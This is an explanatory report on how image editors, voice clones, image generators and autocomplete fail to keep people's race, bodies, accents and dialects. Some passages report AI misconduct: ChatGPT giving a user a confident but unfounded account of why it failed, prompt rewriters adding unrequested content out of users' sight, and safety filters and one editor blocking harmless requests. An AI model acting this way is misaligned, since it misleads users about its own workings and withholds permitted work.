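One possible explanation is that the figures cover only edits that had gone wrong. The main text describes a balanced sample of 500 cases, but an appendix says the researchers re-ran "cases with observed drift". If they did select the failures, any second attempt would probably have brought some improvement, because a face that has already changed race completely cannot get worse. A fairer test would also re-run the same cases with an irrelevant sentence added and compare the results.

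The human ratings give a more believable estimate. Across 500 pairs of pictures from all three editors, the fix lowered scores by 0.14 points for race change, 0.17 for gender change and 0.12 for skin tone. People had rated the original edits about 1.45 for race change, on a scale where 1 means no change, so the fix removed just under a third of the racial change they saw.

It also lowered edit success by 0.43 points, which the researchers attribute to the description leaving the editor less freedom. They consider the loss acceptable because they aimed to preserve the person, though a user who wanted a convincing surgeon might disagree. The loss also complicates the evidence about ability, because part of the gain in likeness may have come from editing less.

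An ability check needs pictures that both fulfill the request and preserve the person, and many of the original edits did both. Qwen completed 93.9% of its edits and changed the person's apparent race in 9.2%. Even if every race change occurred in a completed edit, at least 84% of its pictures fulfilled the request without changing the person's apparent race. The ability is therefore common, though these totals do not show how common it is for each racial group.

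The Codex test requires two different abilities, preserving someone's appearance and recognizing when the user wants it preserved. In this fix, a separate AI model looks at the photo and spells out the user's unstated wish, so the editor only has to follow instructions. An editor could do that without being able to infer from a portrait what should stay the same. A stricter test would add only the instruction "change the clothes and setting but nothing about the person", so that the editor had to get the skin tone from the photo itself.

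Seo and colleagues say that editors should preserve a person's features by default, without users having to list the ones they want to keep. A company could add the description automatically, but it would have to run another AI model on every photo. If it did this for everyone, White users might get weaker edits with almost no gain in likeness. The researchers think that the failures the description doesn't fix will require changes to the editors or their training data.

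### When the measure of likeness may be biased

Many studies measure likeness with face recognition software instead of judges. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that works like an arrow pointing in a particular direction. Photos of the same person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction. If a is the embedding of the original face and b that of the generated one, and both have length 1, the usual similarity score is

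a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) used similarity scores to test tools that place a person's face in a new picture. Their test faces covered every combination of age, race and gender labels equally. The scores varied considerably between age groups.

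They blame unbalanced training data and tried to correct it with about 150,000 synthetic pictures of invented people, balanced by age, race and gender. They then used these to retrain IP-Adapter-FaceID, an add-on that lets the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 copy a face from a photo. The results depended on the prompt:

| Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly describing the face | Face similarity | 68.63 | 71.31 |
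| Mainly describing the face | Match to prompt | 32.91 | 33.27 |
| Placing the person in a scene | Face similarity | 28.81 | 28.49 |
| Placing the person in a scene | Match to prompt | 53.56 | 51.56 |

Retraining raised similarity for the simple portraits and made it more even across age and race groups, but the retrained model did slightly worse on the prompts with richer scenes. The benefit was also smaller for PhotoMaker, another face-copying tool. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so a current generator might respond differently.

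It is also hard to make balanced data with a generator trained on unbalanced photos. Karpukhin and colleagues generated their invented people in nearly equal numbers, then removed faulty pictures and faces that looked too much alike. The look-alikes were concentrated in combinations of labels that were rare in the original training photos. Filtering made the age balance noticeably worse.

An uneven similarity score does not necessarily mean that the generator is at fault. The recognition software might be worse at recognizing some groups, and would then give low scores even to good portraits of them. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that such software may be biased, and their own tests of recognition models show how large the problem can be. For each model, they set the bar for a match so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs showing different people. They then calculated, for each racial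 group,

skewed error ratio = share of true matches missed in the group / share missed overall

A ratio of 1 means that the group fares the same as everyone else. One model's worst-off group had an average ratio of 1.53 over five standard test sets, meaning that the model missed true matches in that group about one and a half times as often as it did overall. A model trained on the researchers' balanced faces had a ratio of 1.10, but it was much less accurate, at 76% compared with 94%. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that a model performs about equally badly for every group.

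These ratios concern race, while the similarity scores varied by age, so the ratios don't prove that the age finding is a measurement error. Researchers could check by scoring pairs of real photos of the same person. If real pairs from one age group also get low scores, part of the gap comes from the recognition software, not the generator.

### A picture with one arm

In the summer of 2025, Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer for Australia, wanted a better headshot. She uploaded a full-length photo to ChatGPT and specified that she was missing her left arm from below the elbow, Rufo (2025) reports in *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases*. She reworded the prompt several times without success. Every attempt showed her with two arms or a prosthetic, according to Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI*. ChatGPT did not produce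 an accurate image until months later, after press attention and reported updates to the model.

The photo and the prompt both specified one arm, so ambiguity can't explain this failure. The errors consistently moved toward a default body. Most users would never notice this default, because people with two arms get what they want from it.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT was unable to draw the picture. ChatGPT told Smith that it lacked the data. That may be true, since photos of women with one arm are presumably rare in its training data, but its explanation is not evidence of the cause. A language model can't look through its training data to find out why a picture went wrong. It generates a plausible explanation, much as it would if asked about another company's software.

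The later success doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may have changed in the meantime. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) provides the closest evidence from that summer. It tested ChatGPT on requests for pictures with odd objects and body parts, giving it three tries at each and describing the mistake after each failure. ChatGPT had failed at 11 of the requests in November 2024. By July 2025 it did much better, though it still made mistakes. So it could draw some unusual bodies around the time that it failed at Smith's request. It may still have been unable to draw a missing forearm, and only repeated attempts with the version that Smith used could show whether it was able to.

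### Unrequested smoothing

Rhiannon Morgan's case is harder to interpret than Smith's because her colleague's instruction is not public. Morgan, who is 30 and lives in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, which makes the skin grow too quickly and blister easily. The edit smoothed her skin and removed the hard patches on her hands. She told reporters that AI could erase years of hospital appointments and bullying in seconds, Tech Times UK reported in October 2026.

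Canva says it does not retouch photos automatically, which leaves several possible explanations. The colleague could have used another tool or chosen an enhancement option without realizing what it did. A generative editor might also redraw the whole picture to move a few parts of it, changing a face even without a retouching feature. Investigators would need the original file, the instruction and the software version to tell these explanations apart.

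AI tools sometimes smooth faces when the user hasn't asked them to. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, the writer asked only for a dog, but the edited picture also showed the writer with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. The writer then asked for a Cruella de Vil costume, and that picture had an even tighter smile and tauter skin. Small changes can add up if each edit starts from the last one.

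The writer at first found the result funny, but Morgan saw a stranger in it. Smoothing alters a person's skin more the further it is from the default, so an editor could apply the same filter to every face and still create a fidelity gap.

In the BBC Wales tests reported alongside Morgan's case, the testers asked the tools to make people look "normal", so the results reveal little about unrequested changes. In the photos they edited, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences and left the clothing and hair unchanged, so at least in those pictures they could alter one feature and preserve others. ChatGPT and Grok made the requested change both times, but Gemini edited one photo and refused to edit another. There were too few photos to tell whether Gemini refused because of the person in the picture or by chance.

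## Voice clones that lose the speaker's accent

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person and can read any text aloud. Like an edited portrait, it can convince strangers and still seem wrong to the person it copies. *Voice cloning*, a technical guide from ElevenLabs, which sells clones, describes two kinds. An *instant* clone can work from less than two minutes of audio and leaves the model unchanged. The model uses the recording as a guide each time it generates speech, much as a chatbot uses a prompt. For a *professional* clone, the company trains the model further on at least about 30 minutes of audio.

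Timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they sing the same note, is present in nearly every moment of a recording, so a few seconds reveal a lot about it. Accent depends on how someone pronounces particular vowels and consonants, and a short recording may not include them all. If the speaker never says a word like "bath", the model has to guess how they would say it. On a separate help page, ElevenLabs tells customers that instant clones rely on an "educated guess" from training data. It says their biggest limitation is with very unusual voices and with accents that were rare in that data.

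In *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, Yang and Hansen (2026) measured how a model's internal activity differed between accented and native speech. They then used that difference to shift new speech toward a neutral accent while largely preserving the speakers' timbre.

### Two surveys of listeners

Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, on accents they labeled African, American, Australian, British and Indian. Their first survey covered stock voices, the ready-made ones that come with each service. The 250 listeners heard only voices labeled with their own accent, but the researchers did not tell them so. The table shows how often listeners chose the same accent as the service's label:

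| Accent | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners also rated how natural and easy to understand the voices were. ElevenLabs scored 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale (p < 0.01), even though almost everyone took its African, Australian and Indian voices for American or British ones. The ratings did not differ significantly between accents, so no one could tell from them that three of the five accents were missing.

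For the second survey, Michel and colleagues cloned recordings from a public archive. Another 250 people compared each clone with its original, again in their own accent and without knowing which was which. They rated how natural both voices sounded and how well one matched the other's way of speaking, from 1% to 100%.

| Result | Speechify | ElevenLabs | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accent match | 69% | 78.5% | Significant (t = 6.64, p < 0.05) |
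| Accents for which the clone seemed more natural than the recording | African, British | American, British | No significant variation across accents for either service |

The paper shows accent-match scores for each accent only in a chart, describes them as relatively consistent, and reports no test of the differences. The survey therefore establishes a difference between two companies, but does not establish that the voice clones reproduce some accents less faithfully than others.

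It could have missed a gap, though. Most speakers in the archive are immigrants, so their country of birth is an unreliable guide to their accent. Survey respondents also rated how well the first voice imitated the second, but they heard the two in random order, so in about half the pairs they were rating how well the person had imitated the clone.

### What only the speaker can judge

Between August and October 2024, Michel and colleagues made voice clones of 26 people from one-minute recordings and interviewed them about the results. Eight participants said that their ElevenLabs clone, made with the Eleven Multilingual v2 model, was indistinguishable from their recording. One Australian noticed that the clone fumbled words just as they had, and wondered if it was a copy of the recording.

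Speechify's clones drew more complaints about lost accents. The paper lists by number the participants who raised each problem, so it is possible to count them by accent:

| Accent | People interviewed | Speechify clone had a weakened, wrong or missing accent | ElevenLabs clone exaggerated or "filtered" the accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Australian | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| African | 6 | 4 | 0 |
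| Indian | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| American | 6 | 2 | 4 |

These numbers are small, and someone who did not mention a problem may still have noticed one. But the British result is surprising, because listeners recognized Speechify's British stock voices 90% of the time. One explanation is that "British" covers many accents. At least two of the five speakers had regional accents, one northern and one Welsh. If a clone replaced either with a standard southern accent, a listener could still correctly call it British, while the speaker would hear that it was wrong.

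People seem to be good at noticing when a clone changes how they speak. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people distinguished recordings of themselves from clones with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent, rhythm and intonation. But listeners judging strangers' voices may be unable to tell the best synthetic speech from a recording.

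Some speakers welcome a changed accent. Five of Michel's participants said they might use a clone professionally, for example to give a presentation. They described their Speechify clones as aspirational because the clones sounded polished, clear and less accented. All five were among the 15 who had said that Speechify weakened, changed or removed their accent.

One of the five, who had a northern accent, had learned from their parents to change how they spoke so that people would not think them unintelligent. A participant with an African accent, which Speechify had also neutralized, said they would not change it for anyone. A service that weakens every accent may suit the first participant in a work presentation, but it goes against the second's wishes. Neither had asked for the change, and a setting that let them choose would serve both.

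### Why naturalness is a poor substitute for likeness

More recent tests score the two separately. For *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners rated 15 freely available cloning systems on 32 speakers with ten English accents. Scores run from 1 to 5:

| Voice | Naturalness | Same speaker | Same accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.05 | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 4.43 | 4.24 | 4.10 |
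| NeuTTS Air | 4.06 | 3.27 | 3.56 |
| MaskGCT | 3.76 | 4.59 | 4.48 |

Five of the 15 systems sounded more natural than the real recordings, which contained some noise, but none matched them on accent or on likeness to the speaker. MaskGCT had the best accent score of the cloning systems but came only tenth for naturalness. Across individual clips, the correlation between naturalness and accent scores was 0.26, so naturalness accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accent scores.

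Choosing the clone that sounds most natural may favor the loss of an accent. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 non-native English speakers living in the US and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs V3, Chatterbox and Coqui-XTTS. When 177 Americans who spoke only English heard the recordings and clones in random order, they rated the clones as more human-like, warmer, more trustworthy and more like native speakers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that listeners think of a human voice as one that speaks fluent, standard English, in which case a clone could be rated more natural because it lost the speaker's accent.

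### Whether newer clones keep accents better

None of the later studies repeats Michel's test on the same speakers, so they cannot show exactly how much has changed since 2024. But in most of the 2026 tests, clones still lose accents, including clones from systems that score well for naturalness.

Zhou and colleagues ran their clips through software that sorts English accents into 16 types. Cloning moved speakers toward American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand accents, and the software put every Coqui-XTTS clone in one of these dominant groups. This drift toward default accents also made people harder to tell apart. A program trained to recognize the speakers was right 85% of the time on the original recordings, while one trained on the clones was right 53% of the time.

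The main test used single sentences of about five seconds, and ElevenLabs now requires at least ten seconds of audio for clones made in its app. When the researchers supplied about 37 seconds, the same changes in style appeared. That is still less than the one to two minutes that ElevenLabs recommends, so a sample of the recommended length might produce a more faithful clone.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 Mandarin speakers with standard accents and 20 with heavy regional ones, using about 20 seconds of audio each. When 67 listeners rated how much each clone sounded like the original speaker, clones of the accented speakers scored lower with AnyVoice (p = 0.011) and MiniMax (p = 0.019). The gap was not significant with ElevenLabs (p = 0.600), but its clones sounded much less like the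 speakers overall, so it may have served both groups about equally badly. Cloning also improved intelligibility more for the accented speakers than for the standard ones. The two groups' recordings came from different collections, which could account for some of the difference.

Zhong and colleagues asked 47 listeners from Scotland and Australia to compare voice clones of speakers from their own region, two Scottish and two Australian, with recordings of the same sentences. On a five-point scale for accent, MaskGCT scored about 2.5 for both Scottish voices, and 2.9 and 3.2 for the Australian ones. F5-TTS, another open system, scored 2.0 and 2.1 for the Scottish voices, and 3.1 and 2.8 for the Australian ones.

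These scores are far below the 4.48 that Huang's listeners, 19 of whom were American, gave MaskGCT. Local listeners may hear differences that Americans miss, but the two studies also used different speakers and recordings. Huang and colleagues found that listeners who shared a speaker's accent tended to give higher accent scores, so local listeners are not always stricter.

*Synthetic Speech, Real Signal* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across eight cloning models, software could identify accents from clones almost as well as from the originals, with a median preservation score of 0.95, where 1 means no loss. However, this shows only that the accents remained distinguishable. If cloning made every accent milder, software could still tell a Scottish speaker from an Indian one, even though both speakers might feel that their clones didn't sound like them.

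Dubbing provides evidence that the models can carry an accent. When a model clones someone's voice into a new language, the accent of the original recording tends to come through, often against the user's wishes. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a way to reduce this in several open models, including MaskGCT and F5-TTS, the two that scored poorly on Scottish voices. Even so, these two may be unable to produce a Scottish accent, so an ability check would need to test that accent directly, for example by giving the model a longer recording of the same speaker.

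ElevenLabs recommends a professional clone to anyone whose accent the instant version misses. That may well work, but it requires a paid plan and at least 30 minutes of good audio. A speaker with a common accent can get a faithful clone from a minute or two of audio, so even if the two clones are equally good, the speaker who needs the professional one has to pay and record more. ElevenLabs has since released a v4 model family, which none of these studies tested.

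### Voices for people who have lost their speech

Someone who can no longer speak cannot record another 30 minutes, and may have only a few old clips. In *Banking on My Voice*, a person with motor neurone disease, whose speech had become slow and slurred, describes getting a clone from ElevenLabs in 2025, made from a short recording from before the illness. They found that it closely resembled their old voice, and hearing it was "beyond moving". The speaker is best placed to judge the likeness, but one success can't show how often such clones keep an accent.

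Clinical research has relied more on software. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* reports on clones made for patients before major tongue surgery. Three speaker-recognition programs generally rated a clone as similar to the patient's recordings as those recordings were to one another. But such programs can miss accent. In the Mandarin study, listeners heard a difference between accented and standard speakers, but five programs detected none once Yang and colleagues had allowed for how much each person's own recordings varied. A patient with a regional accent could therefore get a clone that passes the software's test but sounds like someone from another place. Patients can check by listening to the clone before the operation, while they can still record more.

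## Image prompts written in regional English

The vocabulary of a typed prompt can show where the user comes from. Someone in Singapore might ask an image generator for "a sotong on a counter", where an American would write "a squid on a counter". *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image and video models on 2,100 pairs of prompts like these, which mean the same thing and differ in one word. Because the standard prompt states what the dialect speaker wants, an auditor doesn't have to infer the user's intent, as was necessary with skin tone in the portrait study.

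### Building pairs that mean the same thing

Zhou and colleagues took 1,126 words from dictionaries of regional English, dropped those that might be derogatory or had no standard equivalent, and matched the rest with words in Standard American English. The language model GPT-4o then wrote short prompts of up to about six words and detailed prompts of at least nine, and the researchers replaced the standard word with the dialect word. For example, "brand new sneakers" became "brand new kicks".

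The researchers then recruited 17 dialect speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. They accepted only people whose self-reported dialect matched their result on a grammar quiz. Two speakers independently judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if both said that the dialect prompt made sense, meant exactly the same as the standard one, and could not reasonably be taken another way by a reader of standard English. For example, "A man driving his whip" passes because "whip" must mean a car when someone is driving it, but an American might picture the wrong sport when reading "A woman playing football", so that prompt fails. The check removed 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts and left 4,200.

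The second question makes ambiguity an unlikely explanation for most failures. But 17 people is a small panel for five dialects, and they were checking GPT-4o's sentences, not writing their own. Some pairs are also very easy, such as "a lil dog" for "a little dog" in the public *DialectGen* data. Leaving out words with no standard equivalent also excludes some of the things for which a speaker most needs a regional word. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Indian state of Karnataka reported that a model had produced a scene of mourning for "Onam", the name of a festival.

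### How much one word costs

Each model generated several pictures per prompt, and an AI scorer rated how well they matched the *standard* prompt. The measure is the share of the score that the dialect word costs:

drop = (score with standard prompt − score with dialect prompt) / score with standard prompt

On the short Indian English prompt pairs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 88.69 out of 100 with the standard word and 51.53 with the Indian one, a relative drop of 41.9%. The automatic scorer compares the images from both prompts with the standard English prompt, so the scores don't depend on whether it can interpret Indian words such as "brinjal" (eggplant). People also rated 5% of the outputs in the same way, and the drops in their ratings correlated closely with the automatic ones across models (r = 0.968).

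In the table, the columns for single dialects give automatic scores on short prompts. The last two columns give human ratings for all five dialects together.

| Model | British | Singaporean | African American | Indian | Chicano | All, short | All, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | 10% | 27% | 21% | 41% | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 10% | 25% | 28% | 42% | 43% | 32% | 18% |
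| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 11% | 33% | 31% | 43% | 45% | 36% | 23% |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | 8% | 24% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 39% | 18% |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 4% | 26% | 19% | 32% | 42% | 27% | 12% |
| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | 6% | 13% | 22% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| gpt-image-1 (2025) | 5% | 12% | 26% | 27% | 26% | 22% | 9% |
| Wan 2.1 (video, 2025) | 31% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 44% | 48% | 33% |

Chicano and Indian English words reduce the performance of many image models by around 40%, while British words have little effect. The paper's abstract gives a range of 32% to 48% for state-of-the-art models, but that range excludes the best performers, including gpt-image-1.

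These gaps don't always shrink as models improve, which suggests that they aren't only a quality problem. At OpenAI, the drop on short prompts shrank from 39% for DALL-E 2 to 22% for gpt-image-1. But Stable Diffusion's gap on the short Chicano pairs widened between versions 1.4 and 3.5 Large, as its score on the standard half rose from 79 to 85 and its score on the Chicano half fell from 51 to 49.

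### What a longer prompt can fix

In human ratings, gpt-image-1's performance fell 22% on short prompts and 9% on detailed ones. "A sotong on a counter" gives few clues about what a sotong is, whereas "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral" suggests a sea creature. The smaller drop on detailed prompts is evidence that the model can sometimes infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word from context.

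Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, though. A picture of an aquarium with coral and the wrong animal still matches much of the detailed prompt, whereas a picture of a counter with the wrong thing on it matches less of the short one. Scoring only whether the squid appears would separate this effect from any real improvement in the images.

Dialect speakers get lower-scoring images than standard English speakers even when they write more detailed prompts. On the automatic score, gpt-image-1 averaged 78 on detailed prompts with an Indian English word and 92 on short standard ones. The order was the same for all five dialects. The added detail itself made little difference, since the model scored about as well on detailed prompts as on short ones when every word was standard.

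A user could usually get the right picture by switching to American vocabulary, but they would have to know which of their words the model misreads, and they can't tell that from a bad picture. Speakers of standard English rarely need to make this correction.

### Why the models miss these words

Some dialect words, such as "brinjal", have no other meaning in standard English, and a model may not have learned them. Others also have a standard meaning, such as "whip", which means a car in African American English, and "blur", which means confused in Singapore. Zhou and colleagues report that models tend to default to drawing the standard meaning of these words, even when the rest of the sentence makes it very unlikely.

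The researchers looked for a cause in the training data of text encoders. A typical image generator has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a picture. Much of the encoders' training data is not public, so the researchers searched two large public collections, one of which was LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images. For words with a single meaning, they calculated

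dialect share = uses of dialect word / (uses of dialect word + uses of standard word)

If "brinjal" appeared 3 times for every 97 times "eggplant" did, its share would be 3%. For words with two meanings, the researchers read examples and counted how often the dialect meaning was intended.

| Dialect | Dialect share in LAION-2B | Uses of two-meaning words in the dialect sense |
|---|---|---|
| British | 37% | 26% |
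| African American | 9% | 3% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 0% |
| Indian | 3% | 0% |
| Chicano | 1% | 0% |

Performance generally fell more on rarer dialect words, with the smallest losses on British English and the largest on Indian and Chicano English. gpt-image-1 fits this pattern less well, because its performance fell about as much on African American English words as on the rarer Indian and Chicano ones. Its training data may differ.

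Dialect grammar lowered scores far less than dialect vocabulary did. When 300 prompts used African American grammar but kept the standard words, the scores of three models fell by only 0.7–1.5%. In 100 Indian English pairs, one dialect word lowered the same models' scores by 33–37%, and two or three lowered them by 53–58%. The main benchmark changes one word at a time, so it may understate how far scores fall for people who write as they speak.

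### Teaching the text encoder

Zhou and colleagues' repair retrains only the text encoder. The main training goal is for the new encoder to give a dialect prompt the same embedding that the old encoder gave its standard twin. The penalty for each pair is

1 − cos(new embedding of dialect prompt, old embedding of standard prompt)

This penalty is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. On its own, it could teach the encoder to read "whip" as "car" in every prompt, so a second penalty keeps the embedding unchanged for prompts that use such words in their standard sense. A third protects standard English in general by comparing captions with a fixed set of photos and penalizing the new encoder if its pattern of similarities differs from the old encoder's.

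The table shows automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unchanged model scores about 78 on the standard versions of the dialect prompts, so a score of about 78 on the dialect prompts themselves would close the gap.

| Method | Dialect prompts | Two-meaning words in the standard sense | Ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.8 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Rewriting in the style of DALL-E 3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
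| Translation into standard English by GPT-5 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuning the decoder | 60.9 | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning the decoder on preferred and rejected pictures | 63.5 | 50.3 | 63.9 |
| Retraining the encoder, first penalty only | 78.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Retraining the encoder, all three penalties | 77.7 | 71.2 | 74.8 |

Fine-tuning the decoder slightly improved results for dialect speakers but made them much worse for everyone else. The first penalty alone would have closed one gap while creating another. With all three penalties, results for standard English worsened only slightly, and training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Similar changes raised dialect scores from 62.5 to 86.0 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 51.6 to 75.0 on Wan 2.1.

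The tests of side effects were small. The one for ordinary captions used 50 captions, drawn from the same collection as the training captions. The researchers also split their data by prompt and do not report keeping all of a word's prompts in the same split, so the encoder may have seen many of the test words in training. The repair probably teaches the encoder a list of words, which someone would have to extend as dialects change.

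The decoder could already draw squid and eggplants, so the shortfall came from how the encoder interpreted the prompt. However, the repair is weak evidence that the encoder already had the ability to understand regional words, because training on word pairs can teach it words it never knew. It more likely failed on a word like "brinjal" because it didn't know the word. A developer who knows about the gap and can easily fix it still has to decide whether serving these users is worth the effort.

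### Rewriting the prompt for the user

Another way to handle an unfamiliar word is to have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. With DALL-E 3, rewriting cut the overall drop on short prompts from 27% to 20%. The drop shrank for Chicano, Indian and Singaporean words but grew slightly for African American and British words.

Zhou and colleagues found several kinds of mistakes in prompts rewritten by a language model. The model treated "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, as a misspelling and changed it to "math". It turned a Singaporean student "feeling blur" into "a blurry guy". When a prompt described two kids opening ang pow, or red packets, the model added that the children were happy and that it was Chinese New Year, which led to pictures with lion dances and fireworks. Because a system cannot reliably detect which prompts are in dialect,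 it has to rewrite them all.

When a model translates a prompt, it can add things the user didn't ask for. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the main model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance". The example is a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revision puts the scarf on the otter, which is a reasonable reading of an unclear phrase. But it also adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style", though the user didn't mention style. Many people would like the result, but for someone who wanted a scientific illustration, the addition puts the typical customer's taste ahead of their own.

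Prompt rewriting can hurt people who know exactly what they want, though people with only a vague idea might welcome it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes a December 2023 experiment in which 2,059 people tried to copy a target image using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting they weren't told about. According to Popular AI's *ChatGPT image bias* (2026), the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

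Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed audit of what prompt rewriters add, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They sent 280 everyday scenes, with and without a named country, to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an opposition politician in Australia. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it added a run along the Nile with pyramids in the background. After rewriting, prompts that named the United States differed least from those that named no country. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found the word "traditional" in 88% of DALL-E 3's rewrites of prompts about cooking.

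Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, to test whether the stereotypes came from the rewriter or the image model. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. For India, the image models produced some stereotypes even with the original prompts, and rewriting added others. This part of the audit covered four English-speaking countries and one small rewriting model, GPT-5.4-nano, which the researchers chose partly for its price. They didn't ask users which additions they wanted, and someone who names Finland in a prompt may want snow in the image.

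Developers also use this kind of intervention for their own goals. According to Popular AI, OpenAI began in July 2022 to adjust DALL-E 2's response to prompts that mentioned people without giving a race or gender, so that the pictures would reflect the world's diversity. Without the adjustment, the model's defaults would have determined race and gender, and the user didn't choose those defaults either. The case is different when the user has specified who should appear. OpenAI's March 2025 system card for image generation said that the model should follow users' explicit preferences.

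Users can object to an addition only if they can see it. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers who use its API, but Urman and colleagues note that the web interfaces don't show it. xAI stopped returning its revised prompts around March 2026. Microsoft tells Azure customers that they cannot disable or customize prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3. A product could translate "sotong" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, or show the rewrite and let the user reject it.

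### Tests on 2026 models

OpenAI has replaced gpt-image-1 several times, and its current guide recommends two versions of gpt-image-2.5. The 2026 tests of new image models compare whole languages, so they offer only indirect evidence about dialect. *WeGenBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-Image-2 and Nano-banana-2 and found that every model matched Chinese prompts less closely than English ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points on average. If models do worse in Chinese despite having so much Chinese training data, they may also do worse with rare regional English words, though newer models could be better at guessing those words from context.

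In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied what models add when a prompt leaves something open, such as how a teacher and students behave toward each other. Across 960 scenes, all six systems favored equality over hierarchy and enjoyment over restraint. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English did not reverse any of these leanings. Several systems used their own prompt rewriters, so their leanings could come from either the rewriter or the image model.

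A safety filter can also block a dialect prompt before any image is generated. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 translate 2,400 harmless image prompts into five dialects. NSFW-T, a freely available filter, wrongly flagged 16% of the prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. It rated a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it as safe in standard English and unsafe in African American English. Random typos that changed the prompts' embeddings by a similar amount had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

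The gap in false alarms depends on the filter and the dialect. NSFW-T flagged prompts in Indian English about as often as those in standard English, and flagged prompts in Jamaican English less often. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any dialect. No native speakers checked the translations, which may exaggerate how people write. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on equal amounts of text in all six varieties, the gap disappeared.

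## Writing suggestions for Indian and American writers

A dialect speaker who asks for an image of a squid can see when the picture shows something else. A poor writing suggestion is harder to notice because it is fluent and becomes part of the user's own text. Many email programs and word processors offer suggestions as *autocomplete*, in which a few words appear in gray after the cursor and the writer either presses a key to insert them or keeps typing.

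Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how autocomplete affected the writing of 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time of the study. They gave the model the topic but not the writer's country.

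For Indian writers, the first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In a preliminary check, however, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian.

### Time saved

| Average per essay | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
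| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 31% |

Indian writers saved slightly more time than American writers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). These times do not support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans gained more efficiency.

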